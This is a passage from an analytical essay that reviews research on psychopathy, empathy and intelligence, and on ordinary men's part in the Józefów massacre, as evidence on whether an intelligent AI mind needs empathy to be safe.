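The total score includes impulsiveness and crime, though, and the argument is about coldness. In the preprint, the correlation was −0.09 for the lifestyle-antisocial side of psychopathy and almost exactly zero for the interpersonal-affective side. The second figure hides a split. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, went with slightly *higher* intelligence, while affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, went with slightly lower intelligence. Both correlations were around 0.15 in size. (Michels found no link for the interpersonal traits.)

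The most callous people may be slightly less intelligent than average, or they may only appear to be. More intelligent people can talk about remorse more convincingly in an interview, so raters may score them as less callous.

Prison samples make these figures harder to trust. Nearly everyone in them has a fairly high psychopathy score, so researchers are comparing high scorers with very high scorers, which shrinks the correlation. If the true correlation were −0.32 and the sample had only a third of the usual spread in psychopathy scores, researchers would find about −0.11.

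Michels saw something like this in the raw data from seven studies of 966 people. Most of the individual studies showed a correlation of about −0.1, but in the combined data it was −0.32. However, if one study tested violent men who had left school early and another tested better-educated people who had done little wrong, schooling alone could produce a correlation in the combined data that existed in neither group. Michels puts more trust in the main analysis, and mentions another study in which correcting for the restricted range did not change the overall results. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues also found no significant difference between prison, clinical and community samples.

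Prison studies also include only people who were caught. If intelligent psychopaths mostly stay out of prison, these studies underestimate how intelligent psychopaths are, and no statistical correction can replace the missing data.

For each of these correlations, the next table gives the expected IQ of someone two standard deviations above average on the trait, which is higher than about 98% of people. It assumes that the trait and IQ both follow a bell curve and that IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the expected IQ is 100 + 15 × 2 × the correlation.

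| Correlation | Where it comes from | Expected IQ | Chance of an IQ above 100 | Chance of an IQ above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link at all | 100 | 50% | 2.3% |
| −0.07 | Total psychopathy, pooled studies | 97.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| −0.15 | Affective traits only (approximate) | 95.5 | 38% | 1.0% |
| −0.32 | Raw data from seven studies | 90.4 | 25% | 0.3% |

Even by the lowest estimate, one in four highly psychopathic people has an above-average IQ, though the typical psychopath is not exceptionally intelligent. A high IQ doesn't guarantee good planning, as the case of Damasio's patient Elliot shows.

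### Unable to feel, or not in the habit?

Someone who "lacks" empathy may be unable to feel for others, or may have the ability but not usually use it. A deaf man and a man who isn't listening both miss what you say, but only the second will hear you if you ask for his attention. If psychopaths can feel for others but usually don't, they aren't examples of minds without affective empathy.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a 2013 experiment in which Meffert and colleagues asked people with psychopathy to pay attention to another person's pain. These participants and a comparison group watched clips of a hand being hurt while lying in a brain scanner. They also watched while trying to imagine what the person in the clip was experiencing. Finally, they experienced what the clips showed themselves, so the researchers could record each participant's brain response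 to their own pain and look for the same activity during the clips.

When the people with psychopathy only watched, they did not show significant overlap between the two kinds of activity, unlike the other group. When they followed the instruction to imagine the other person's experience, their overlap was similar to the other group's. This suggests that psychopaths can empathise but don't do it unprompted.

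The review calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests entirely on brain activity. A man told to imagine someone else's pain might do so by picturing the blow landing on his own hand. His brain would then respond much as it does to his own pain, though he felt nothing for the other person.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) separated these two possibilities in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, 44 scored 21 to 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The men looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to somebody else. The high scorers showed typical brain responses when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined another person in pain.

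A later experiment with very different participants supports the same conclusion. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, 100 female undergraduates looked at pictures of injuries while electrodes recorded a brain response that reflects sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer. The more callous women showed a weaker response when they imagined someone else in the picture, but not when they imagined themselves.

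These two experiments are better evidence than Meffert's about whether psychopaths can feel for others on request, because they compare imagined pain to oneself with imagined pain to someone else. They suggest that instructing them to often isn't enough. But both found a weaker response than other people's, which doesn't show that callous people feel nothing.

The results also bear on Millidge's view that psychopaths have faulty reward learning. In both experiments, psychopaths responded weakly only to other people's pain, which suggests that their values do not extend to others, not that their values are weaker in general.

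### Counting someone else's dots

Psychopaths seem better at switching on cognitive empathy. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested prisoners with a game that *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* also describes. The player sees a room with dots on the walls and a human figure, the avatar, standing in it. Some dots may be behind the avatar. On each turn, the player reports how many dots either he or the avatar can see.

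Suppose the player can see two dots and the avatar can see only one. Most people are slow to give the avatar's count because their own view interferes. More surprisingly, they are also slow to give their *own* count. They seem to work out what the avatar sees even though nobody asked them to and it slows them down.

The psychopathic prisoners could accurately report what the avatar saw when asked, although their own view interfered, as it usually does for people. When they counted what they saw themselves, the avatar's view interfered much less than it does for other people. In Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers says that psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts, but only when they have a specific goal that requires it.

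That would explain how a man can understand a widow well enough to sell her a worthless bond but fail to notice that he has upset his sister. However, a dot-counting game is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Some critics of the game point out that people slow down in much the same way when an arrow replaces the avatar, so the effect may depend more on where people look than on what they think about other minds.

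Other tasks show a similar contrast. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly asks them to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse when it doesn't. For a generally intelligent mind, it may be enough to empathize only when a task requires it. A negotiator, for example, needs to work out what the person across the table wants, but not what everyone else in the building is feeling.

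### What people report and what they can do

Some meta-analyses seem to contradict this picture. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two recent ones that linked psychopathy to deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger affective deficits. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 people and found that, of the three dark traits, psychopathy had the strongest negative link with affective empathy, stronger than the −0.29 for Machiavellianism. However, *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* cites meta-analytic evidence that psychopaths can explicitly understand other people's distress.

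The disagreement may be partly due to researchers measuring empathy differently. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, the same people filled in an empathy questionnaire and took a performance test. These are the correlations with psychopathic traits, adjusted for age and gender.

| | Questionnaire | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Cognitive empathy | −0.55 | −0.04 (not significant) |

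People with more psychopathic traits described themselves as bad at understanding others, but did no worse on the test. Perhaps they can see things from someone else's point of view but rarely do, and rate themselves accordingly. A meta-analysis that includes many questionnaires will then show a deficit in cognitive empathy that doesn't appear on tests of ability.

The affective result is less secure than it looks, because even the test relies on people's own ratings of how strongly they feel with the person in a photograph, and nobody can check those ratings. A psychopath could overstate his feelings to look good or understate them to look tough.

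Two other studies fit the same pattern. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners judged what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes. Their scores on this test had a correlation of 0.09 with their total PCL-R scores and −0.01 with the affective items. A study of 110 young adults by Lockwood and colleagues, described in the review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, found that psychopathic traits were associated with less sharing of other people's feelings but not with worse perspective-taking. Autistic traits had the opposite pattern.

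People with psychopathic traits tend to have less affective empathy, but a correlation of −0.35 is too weak to support the popular idea that they have none. Someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathic traits would be expected to score 0.7 standard deviations below average in affective empathy. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 23% of people with that psychopathy score would have more affective empathy than the average person. The true link is probably stronger, because no test measures either trait perfectly, but a high psychopathy score doesn't establish that someone lacks empathy.

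### Fear, punishment and attention

Psychopaths are also unusual in ways other than low empathy. In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken built a maze out of levers. At each step one lever was right, and one of the wrong ones gave an electric shock. Psychopathic offenders learned the right route about as well as other people, but they were worse at learning to avoid the levers that shocked them. Their skin also reacted less to a buzzer that warned of a shock. Their difficulty avoiding shocks seemed to come from too little fear rather than low intelligence.

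In later experiments, psychopaths learned to avoid a wrong choice about as well as other people when it cost them money instead of causing a shock. Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, found that they did badly at games in which they could both win and lose, but not at games in which they could only lose. James Blair's group tested reversal learning, the ability to change a choice when it stops being rewarded. Psychopathic adults learned as well as other people which option usually won, but made more mistakes after the winning and losing options were swapped.

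Newman suspected that the underlying problem was attention. On his account, a psychopath who is pursuing a goal doesn't notice anything outside it, including signs of danger. In a later experiment, psychopathic prisoners showed a normal fear response when their task was to watch for the warning signal, and a weak one when their task was to look for something else. Baskin-Sommers also worked on that experiment, and its result closely resembles the one with the dots. Psychopaths may miss a warning, or another person's point of view, because it isn't part of what they are trying to do.

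These problems, like impulsiveness, could explain why psychopaths fail at things, so we can't assume that low empathy causes the failures. They matter less for the existence proof. A man with no affective empathy who plans well despite a poor sense of danger is at least as good a counterexample as one with a normal sense of danger. But people with these problems often don't plan well, so fewer of them will qualify as counterexamples.

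### Successful psychopaths

People who are callous but not impulsive would be a cleaner test, and some evidence suggests that callousness and antisocial traits have different effects. In *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, offenders played a dice game in which they could make safer or riskier bets. Those with more antisocial traits made riskier bets, and the correlation between these traits and the score for good choices was −0.35. The correlation for callousness was 0.18, which was not statistically significant but, if anything, would suggest that callous men bet more sensibly.

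This counts slightly against Millidge's prediction that the coldest people will be the worst at learning from their own losses. But the study had only about 60 offenders, and a player can do well at a dice game by working out the odds, without learning much from punishment.

Psychologists often call the callous, unemotional side of psychopathy "primary" and the impulsive side "secondary". *Dangerously Intelligent* (Silverio, Lyons and Burton, 2023) links primary psychopathy to success in careers and education, and secondary psychopathy to crime. The argument that general intelligence doesn't require empathy relies on examples of callous but successful people. Michels, however, finds no convincing evidence that people with dark traits get ahead.

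Some of the evidence that psychopathic traits help people succeed concerns traits other than coldness. O'Boyle and colleagues cite a study in which boldness predicted how well American presidents performed. But a bold president may care about people as much as anyone, so we can learn little from this finding about minds without empathy.

Adrian Raine's group gave the PCL-R to men from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and compared high scorers who had criminal convictions with "successful" psychopaths, high scorers who had none. The successful psychopaths did better on a card-sorting test of flexible thinking than both the convicted men and the ordinary men in the comparison group. Their hearts also sped up more under stress than those of the convicted men.

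This is close to what Damasio would predict, because the men who stayed out of trouble had bodily warnings to rely on. It also fits the swindler who feels nothing for his victims but is terrified of prison. However, the groups were small, and "successful" meant only that no court had convicted the men. A temporary worker can avoid conviction for some crimes without planning anything difficult.

Callous people with good self-control are a cleaner test than violent prisoners, but researchers know much less about them. They don't turn up in prisons or clinics, and they have little reason to volunteer for brain scans. Studies of students find people with mildly raised psychopathic traits, many of whom probably have a fair amount of empathy.

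### Is psychopathy a real thing?

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who teaches philosophy and forensic science at the University of Toronto, thinks much of this research is based on a mistake. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he criticises both the science of psychopathy and the way courts use the diagnosis. He argues that psychopaths are not meaningfully more dangerous than other criminals or psychologically different from them, and he wants the legal system to stop assessing people for psychopathy. The book also examines whether psychopaths are untreatable or "morally colorblind", and it calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", meaning one that persists despite the evidence against it.

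Larsen is particularly critical of brain research. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, he complains that scientists have presented MRI experiments as validation of the diagnosis, which makes it look more scientific to courts and clinicians. His book reviews three decades of such experiments to see whether psychopathy has a basis in the brain. His criticism is a good reason to be careful with Meffert's and Decety's results, which suggest different conclusions even though both teams scanned people who were trying to imagine someone else's pain.

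Other researchers think the construct is sound. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues call it "psychometrically robust" and say that decades of work support the reliability and validity of the measures. They cite a meta-analysis of 53 studies, with more than 10,000 participants, in which psychopathy predicted juvenile delinquency. Researchers still dispute how well psychopathy predicts danger in general, and *Psychopathy and dangerousness* reviewed 33 studies on the question.

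This defence addresses only part of Larsen's criticism. A scale that counts past offences and impulsiveness can predict further offences without measuring empathy. It can also be reliable, in the sense that two raters give the same man the same score, and still group together people who have little in common.

Studies of students and ordinary volunteers are a better reply on empathy because they don't depend on whether "psychopath" is a useful label for a criminal. In the electrode experiment, callous women, who needed no diagnosis to take part, responded less to other people's pain. Larsen also compares psychopaths mainly with other criminals. Even if the two groups have similar empathy, both might have less than the general population.

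If Larsen is right, though, we can't assume that everyone diagnosed with psychopathy lacks empathy. Anyone who wants to use the argument from psychopathy has to find particular people and test them.

### How much of the first step survives

One highly intelligent person without affective empathy would be enough to show that intelligence doesn't require it, even if such people were less intelligent on average. If affective empathy and IQ were unrelated, about 230 people in a city of a million would be in the lowest 1% for affective empathy and have an IQ above 130. If colder people were slightly less intelligent, with a correlation of 0.15, there would still be about 80. It would be very surprising if none of them could plan well.

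These people would have very little affective empathy, but might still have some. A clear case would be someone who showed no response to other people's pain on several different measures, even when he had a good reason to try, and had also carried out difficult plans over many years. The studies of empathy here compare groups, and one group can respond less than another without including such a person.

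A brilliant man with hardly any feeling for others is enough to refute the claim that a mind can't perform well without strong feelings for others. So is a man who could feel for his victims but doesn't while he plans a fraud, because he evidently manages the planning without it. But neither man refutes the claim that building an intelligent mind always produces some affective empathy, since that claim is consistent with empathy that is faint or appears only on request. Refuting it would take an intelligent person with no capacity for affective empathy at all.

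The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the first step, that some people reason well while having or using so little affective empathy that it barely affects what they do. These studies haven't established the stronger version, that some people reason well with no affective empathy at all, though that may well be true of somebody.

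## Whether people who commit atrocities lack empathy

Most people who commit atrocities may not be psychopaths. A genocide needs thousands of willing participants, and there aren't enough psychopaths to supply them. People who worry about callous AI often picture a psychopath who plans well and feels nothing for anyone, but if people with ordinary feelings do most of the killing, psychopathy may be the wrong model of a dangerous mind.

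Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 psychopaths, or 1% of the population, and all 10 join in a mass killing along with 10% of the other 990 people. Psychopaths would then be 10 of the 109 killers, or about 9%. This share depends heavily on how many of the other residents take part.

| Share of other people who take part | Killers in the town | Psychopaths among the killers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 91% |
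| 1% | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 109 | 9% |
| 85% | 852 | 1% |

Psychopaths may be most of the people who commit a crime that hardly anyone else will commit, but they can only be a tiny minority of the perpetrators when a government organises the crime and most people go along with it.

People easily confuse the share of killers who are psychopaths with how likely psychopaths are to kill. In the third row, 91% of the killers aren't psychopaths, yet each psychopath is still ten times as likely to kill as anyone else. A historian asking who did the killing needs the first figure, but someone deciding whether to trust a mind without empathy needs the second.

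### How common psychopathy is

The 1% in the example is roughly right. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults. Prevalence was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter version, and averaged 5.4% in studies that used other measures, mostly questionnaires. The overall estimate was 4.5%. Individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, so the estimate depends heavily on which measure is used and who is sampled.

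*Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) reports a survey of 638 people in British homes, which used the 12-item short version of the PCL-R. It found psychopathy in 0.6% of participants, even with a cut-off that other researchers use for milder, "subclinical" cases. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 people and found low rates with all of them.

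Psychopathy is much more common among prisoners than among people living in households. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales*, rated 496 prisoners from a national survey that covered all 131 prisons. The table compares their results with the household results and with the North American and homicide figures that Sanz-García and colleagues cite.

| Group | Measure | Psychopaths |
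|---|---|---|
| People in British homes | Short version, 13 or more out of 24 | 0.6% |
| General adult population | PCL-R or short version | 1.2% |
| Women in prison, England and Wales | PCL-R, 30 or more | 1.9% |
| Men in prison, England and Wales | PCL-R, 30 or more | 7.7% |
| Women in prison, North America | PCL-R, 30 or more | 10.3% |
| Men in prison, North America | PCL-R, 30 or more | 15.7% |
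| Homicide offenders | PCL-R, 30 or more | 27.8% |

The English and Welsh figures may be lower partly because the national survey included open prisons too. Earlier researchers mostly studied men in high- and medium-security prisons, where psychopaths are probably concentrated.

Comparing 27.8% with 1.2% implies that psychopaths are about 30 times as likely as other people to commit homicide. This is a poor estimate of how much a lack of empathy contributes to homicide, because the PCL-R gives points for crime and because most killers are men, who are more often psychopathic than women. The figure still suggests that psychopaths are more dangerous than other people, but psychopathy is unlikely to explain most homicides, since about 72% of homicide offenders don't reach the cut-off.

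### Psychopathy and everyday violence

*Psychopathy and dangerousness* pooled results from ten meta-analyses with about 77,000 people and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and a broad measure of dangerousness. The measure included violence, reoffending, breaking prison rules and aggressive answers on questionnaires. Differences in psychopathy therefore account for about 8% of the differences in dangerousness. Few other psychiatric conditions predict dangerousness as well, according to the review.

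Larsen and other critics doubt that psychopaths are especially dangerous, and the points that the PCL-R gives for past crimes probably do inflate the link between psychopathy and aggression somewhat. The link was stronger in studies where people rated themselves than in those where clinicians rated them, even though many questionnaires give less weight to crime. This may not answer the critics, because people willing to call themselves callous may also be willing to call themselves aggressive, which would strengthen the correlation however they behave.

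In the British household survey, the 2.1% of people with the highest psychopathy scores accounted for 18.7% of the violent incidents, nearly eleven times as many per head as everyone else. The other 98% still accounted for more than four-fifths of the incidents.

The argument about AI concerns coldness, though, which may not be the part of psychopathy that predicts crime. One study followed released offenders for up to 20 years. The lifestyle and antisocial items of the PCL-R predicted who would offend again, mostly weakly, but the interpersonal and affective items, which include the only one about empathy, did not. One study can't prove that callousness is harmless, but this result is a reason not to attribute the whole correlation of 0.28 to a lack of empathy.

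Most violent people also do not score high. In 11 studies from German-speaking countries, the usual cut-offs identified only about 27% of the offenders who were violent again after release. *Predicting Institutional Violence* followed 114 men in a Mexican prison for three months. Of these, 24 were violent, though none caused a serious injury. Only one of the 114 scored above 30, so at least 23 of the 24 were not psychopaths by the usual standard. Researchers still argue about using the scale to assess the risk of violence in institutions. In *Reliability and validity of the psychopathy checklist-revised in the assessment of risk*, Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), including Hare, respond to critics of this use.

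### A massacre that the men could refuse

These studies are about crimes that the state punishes. When the state orders the killing, many more people take part, which lowers the share of them who could be psychopaths.

In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) reconstructed one such killing from the postwar interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, which had about 500 men. Most of the rank and file were Hamburg workers such as dock workers, truck drivers and clerks. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. On July 13, 1942, they drove to the Polish village of Józefów with orders to send the young Jewish men to a work camp and shoot the other Jews, about 1,500 women, children and old people, on the spot.

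Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes when he told them. He said he didn't like the orders. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. After a pause one man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men stepped out. A lieutenant had refused the day before to help shoot unarmed women and children, and Trapp's adjutant had given him another job.

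More men dropped out as the day went on. Some asked their sergeants to release them, some lingered around the trucks looking busy, and some shot a few people and then couldn't continue. Most kept shooting until dusk. In an excerpt from *Ordinary Men*, his later book on the battalion, Browning (2024) estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

Defendants in postwar trials often said that they would have been shot or sent to a concentration camp for refusing. Browning replies that in 45 years of trials, no defendant could document a case of anyone being punished this way for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The lieutenant who had refused went home to Hamburg after a few months, and his superiors promoted him. Others did face lesser penalties. One man who hadn't joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion, and a vengeful officer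 put another on a firing squad because he had not yet shot anyone. But these risks were small compared with what the battalion was doing to its victims.

If 1.2% of the battalion's 500 men were psychopaths, there were six of them. Sanz-García and colleagues' highest estimate for men, which includes the looser questionnaires, is 7.9%, or about 40 men. If 80% of the battalion killed, at least 360 of the 400 killers were not psychopaths, even using the higher estimate.

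The killers also can't have been much colder, on average, than the battalion as a whole, because they made up nearly all of it. Suppose that 85% of the men killed, that empathy follows a bell curve, and that the killers were exactly the 85% with the least empathy. Their average would still be only about 0.27 standard deviations below the battalion's.

This calculation assumes that the battalion was an ordinary group of men to begin with, and Browning gives good reasons to think so. The government had drafted most of the rank and file, and it sent the battalion to Poland because no other kind of unit was available. Men attracted to violence had other careers open to them in Nazi Germany, so the reserves may have had fewer such men than usual. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party, a high share for mostly working-class men. Recruiters may have preferred party members,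 though Browning found no document that establishes this. Such a preference would have selected for political loyalty rather than for a taste for violence.

### What the policemen felt

The men's behaviour suggests many of them felt something for the people they killed. Most avoided shooting infants, although they had been ordered to shoot them. Some deliberately missed. One lost his nerve after shooting his first victim, an old woman. Another vomited in the forest after four rounds. That night a man woke from a nightmare firing his gun into the barracks ceiling.

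We should treat this evidence with caution because it comes mainly from men who talked to prosecutors about 20 years later and had good reason to stress how horrified they had been. Nobody tested their empathy, and someone whose uniform is covered in blood may be sick from disgust without feeling anything for the victim. But a battalion of men who felt nothing for their victims would probably not have behaved like this.

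Their distress did little to protect anyone. After Józefów, the battalion usually left the most brutal work to auxiliaries recruited from prisoners of war. It put far more Jews on trains to the Treblinka death camp than it shot, so most of the killing happened out of the policemen's sight. The men later described these deportations with detachment, saying they had only stood in the cordon. A policeman who didn't drink said the others drank so much because the life was unbearable sober.

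Alcohol and distance from the killing made the policemen feel better, but the killing continued. They felt personal distress without much concern for the victims, like the neighbour who cuts her visit short because the widow's grief upsets her. A person can feel others' pain sharply and still look for a way to feel it less. Affective empathy may therefore stop people from shooting someone at close range without stopping them from loading victims onto a deportation train.

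Browning knows of no other commander who openly invited his men to stay out of a killing, as Trapp did at Józefów. That makes Józefów a better test of what people will do by choice, because in most units a man could at least believe that he had to obey.

### Leaders and followers

The people who chose the policy may have been quite different from the men who carried it out at Józefów, and the 9% calculation can't rule this out. If ten men plan a massacre and ten thousand carry it out, all ten planners could be psychopaths and still be only about 0.1% of the perpetrators.

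The Nazi leadership chose its organisers much more carefully than its ordinary policemen. Browning cites research that Reinhard Heydrich's office spent considerable time selecting officers for the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing squads. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, kept Odilo Globocnik in charge of the killing in the Lublin district despite a record of corruption and objections from within the party. Only 96 of about 400 staff moved from the programme that killed disabled people in Germany to the death camps in Poland, and the journalist Gitta Sereny concluded that someone must have picked them with special care. Such selection could favour callous people, but it could equally favour loyal or efficient ones, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

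Callous people may rise to the top in any large organisation, but studies of businesses give only limited support for this. Sanz-García and colleagues put the rate of psychopathy at 12.9% in samples of managers and other employees from businesses, compared with 1.9% in community samples. The business figure comes from three studies with a total of 668 people, and two of them used questionnaires, which tend to give higher rates. Results from a business such as an advertising agency are also weak evidence about who runs a dictatorship.

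The officers of Battalion 101 reacted to the killings very differently. Trapp wept "like a child", complained about his orders, and stayed in the village while his men shot people in the forest. Lieutenant Gnade, a 48-year-old reservist, became the battalion's most sadistic killer. Captain Hoffmann, a young SS officer, developed stomach cramps, which Browning thinks the killings helped cause, and hid them to keep his command. The lieutenant who had refused, whom Browning calls Buchmann, told Trapp he would not take part in further actions against Jews without an explicit order.

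Trapp is probably the strongest counterexample to the idea that atrocities need callous leaders. All the evidence indicates that he pitied the people he was about to have killed, yet he still passed on the order. Gnade's case shows that some perpetrators were cruel by inclination, but the massacre did not depend on him.

### Obedience and conformity

Stanley Milgram's experiments are the best-known attempt to explain why people with ordinary feelings commit atrocities. Milgram, an American psychologist, told volunteers they were helping with research on learning. A scientist instructed them to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers heard him complain, cry out, beg for help and finally go silent. Browning summarises how the volunteers behaved in different versions of the experiment.

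| Version | What the volunteers did |
|---|---|
| They could hear the victim | About two-thirds obeyed to the end |
| They could see him as well | 40% obeyed to the end |
| They had to force his hand onto the shock plate | 30% obeyed to the end |
| They did a secondary task and someone else gave the shocks | Nearly all went along |
| Someone without authority gave the orders | None obeyed |
| Other participants, really actors, refused to go on | 90% refused too |
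| They could choose the level of shock | Nearly all gave the minimum |

People who felt nothing for the victim would have had no reason to care whether they could see or touch him. Obedience fell by more than half when volunteers had to hold his hand down, so many of them presumably did feel something. (The last row shows only that few were sadists, since an indifferent person would also have no reason to choose a strong shock.) Because similar volunteers took part in each version, differences in their empathy can't explain why obedience varied from none to nearly complete.

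The experiments differ from Józefów in important ways, as Milgram knew. The scientist assured the volunteers that the shocks would do no lasting harm, while the policemen knew they were killing people. Browning also doubts that authority was the main influence on the policemen. Trapp was a weak authority who had practically invited them to refuse, although he said the orders came from the highest quarter.

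Browning gives more weight to conformity than to authority. In another of Milgram's experiments, two actors kept proposing stronger shocks, and a volunteer who would probably have chosen the weakest shock on his own raised the shocks about half as far as they proposed. One policeman said he had shot people because he didn't want his comrades to think he was a coward. Milgram noticed that people prefer to blame authority because it makes them feel less responsible, so Browning suspects that conformity mattered even more than the policemen admitted.

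This is a problem for Byrnes's hope that Approval Reward, the drive to have other people think well of us, might keep an AI from being ruthless. The policemen seem to have had a strong drive for approval. A man who refused to shoot left his share of the killing to friends who might despise him for it, so wanting their approval gave him a reason to shoot. Several of those who refused said it was easier for them because they had businesses to go back to and didn't need a career in the police. A drive for approval makes people behave well only if they want approval from people who would disapprove of cruelty.

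Personality still made some difference. Browning compares the battalion with Philip Zimbardo's mock prison experiment at Stanford, which excluded people with unusual test results and chose the guards at random. About a third of the eleven guards became cruel, others were strict but fair, and only two treated the prisoners kindly. The battalion likewise had eager killers, a larger group that killed when assigned to, and a few who refused. But the behavior of eleven volunteers who knew they were in a mock prison is weak evidence about men who shot real people.

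### Belief in the cause

Some people do terrible things because they think they are doing right. Milgram believed that people obey more willingly when they see their actions as serving a good end. His volunteers thought science was worthwhile, so they may have been supporting a cause as well as obeying the experimenter.

Trapp gave his men a moral reason of this kind when he told them that their task might be easier if they remembered that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Two witnesses recalled him adding that the Jews of the village had supported the partisans. The men could tell themselves that they were shooting to protect German children, although the shooting had nothing to do with that.

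It is hard to say how many of them believed it. Browning looked at about 200 weekly circulars that the police used for ideological training and found only two articles wholly about Jews. He thinks one was so ponderous that its readers may have lost interest. Longer pamphlets set out Nazi race theory in detail, but ended with a call for the men to have more children. Browning doubts that this material turned anyone into a killer.

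On the other hand, the policemen had spent nine years under a government that constantly attacked Jews, so they didn't need a circular to learn that it regarded Jews as enemies. The postwar interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism, and the men didn't bring it up. We therefore can't judge from their testimony how much hatred contributed, or conclude from their silence that there was none.

### Empathy for one's own side

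Trapp's reminder about German women and children was itself an appeal to empathy. Someone who cared about nobody would have found it irrelevant.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to join an attack on another group. Joining would benefit its own group by 4 and harm the outsiders by 10, and the risk and effort would be a loss of 1 for the planner. As before, the planner counts other people's gains and losses at a fraction of its own, here 0.5 for anyone it cares about.

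| Whom the planner cares about | Value of joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1 | Stays out |
| Its own group only | −1 + 2 = 1 | Joins |
| Everyone | −1 + 2 − 5 = −4 | Stays out |

In this example, a planner with some empathy does more harm than a planner with none. But indifference isn't safe either, because the planner that cares about nobody would also join if the attackers offered loot worth 2. The planner that cares about everyone would still stay out. Adding empathy makes a mind less dangerous only if it extends to the people that mind might hurt.

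People often suppress their empathy for the other side in a conflict, as the Israeli and Palestinian adolescents soon did. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that people must learn to do this, because evolution couldn't have encoded in advance who would be on which side. He adds that mass murder typically follows a long period in which the killers' society dehumanises the victims. This suggests that empathy for strangers is fairly automatic, since otherwise there would be no need to suppress it, but the support for his view is modest because dehumanising propaganda could also serve to make people angry or afraid.

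Browning similarly thinks that war divides the world into "our people" and "the enemy", and that this division and racial stereotypes together made the victims seem remote even to men standing right behind them.

A few policemen lost their sense of distance from the victims. One asked to stop after discovering that his second victim was a mother from the German city of Kassel who was there with her daughter. Buchmann, explaining why he had refused, mentioned that he already knew many Jews through his business, which no other witness brought up. But familiarity was far from a reliable protection. Several men remembered meeting Jews from Hamburg and Bremen at Józefów, and some members of the battalion had guarded the building where the police collected Hamburg's Jews for deportation the previous autumn.

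Most perpetrators of atrocities don't share a lack of empathy, so psychopathy is a poor explanation of mass killing. The same evidence undermines the hope that a mind with human-like empathy would be safe, because hundreds of policemen who probably had such empathy spent a day shooting children. Neither point affects the claim that a mind can be intelligent without empathy, because the policemen's feelings don't show which feelings intelligence requires.

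### What restrains psychopaths

Most psychopaths never commit an atrocity, and most are not in prison at any one time. Coid and colleagues' figures imply that about 4,600 of the 61,944 prisoners in England and Wales in 1997 were psychopaths. If 0.6% of the roughly 37 million people aged 16 to 74 were psychopaths, there were about 220,000 outside prison. That estimate is inflated because the household survey behind it used a looser cut-off than the prison survey. But even if only one in ten of them met the stricter cut-off, there would have been nearly five psychopaths outside prison for each one inside. Some of those outside had no doubt been in prison before or would be later.

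A psychopath who doesn't care about his neighbours usually has no reason to kill them. The planner with *w* = 0 harms people only when it gains from doing so, and murder rarely benefits it. If a man at Józefów had cared neither about the victims nor about what his comrades thought, he might have accepted Trapp's offer just to avoid a disgusting day's work. Gnade, who enjoyed the killing, seems closer to a planner with a negative *w*.

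Self-interest also gives a callous person reason to obey the law. He may keep his promises because he needs people to trust him, and avoid stealing because he doesn't want to go to prison. Fear of punishment probably restrains psychopaths less than other people, given how poorly Lykken's offenders learned to avoid shocks, but a man with little fear can still work out that a crime isn't worth the risk. Those who can't tend to get arrested, which also limits the harm they do. Age also helps. In the 20-year follow-up, offenders who were older when they left prison reoffended less, including those with high psychopathy scores.

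Lack of power may be the largest restraint on psychopaths. Killing 1,500 people in a day took some 500 men, a fleet of trucks and the protection of a state. A psychopath acting alone has none of these. To get them, he would have to win over many people and follow a plan for years without impulsively wrecking it. Some psychopaths probably also have a little feeling for others, as the experiments on empathy suggest, and it may be enough to stop them when they have little to gain.

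Surveys of psychopathy don't measure these restraints separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Most of the restraints depend on the psychopath's circumstances. A callous man who lives quietly in a town with honest police might behave very differently under a government that armed him, gave him a list of people to kill and promised not to prosecute him. Whether the same restraints would work on an AI system depends on how similar its circumstances are to the psychopath's.

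## How far psychopaths and AI systems are alike

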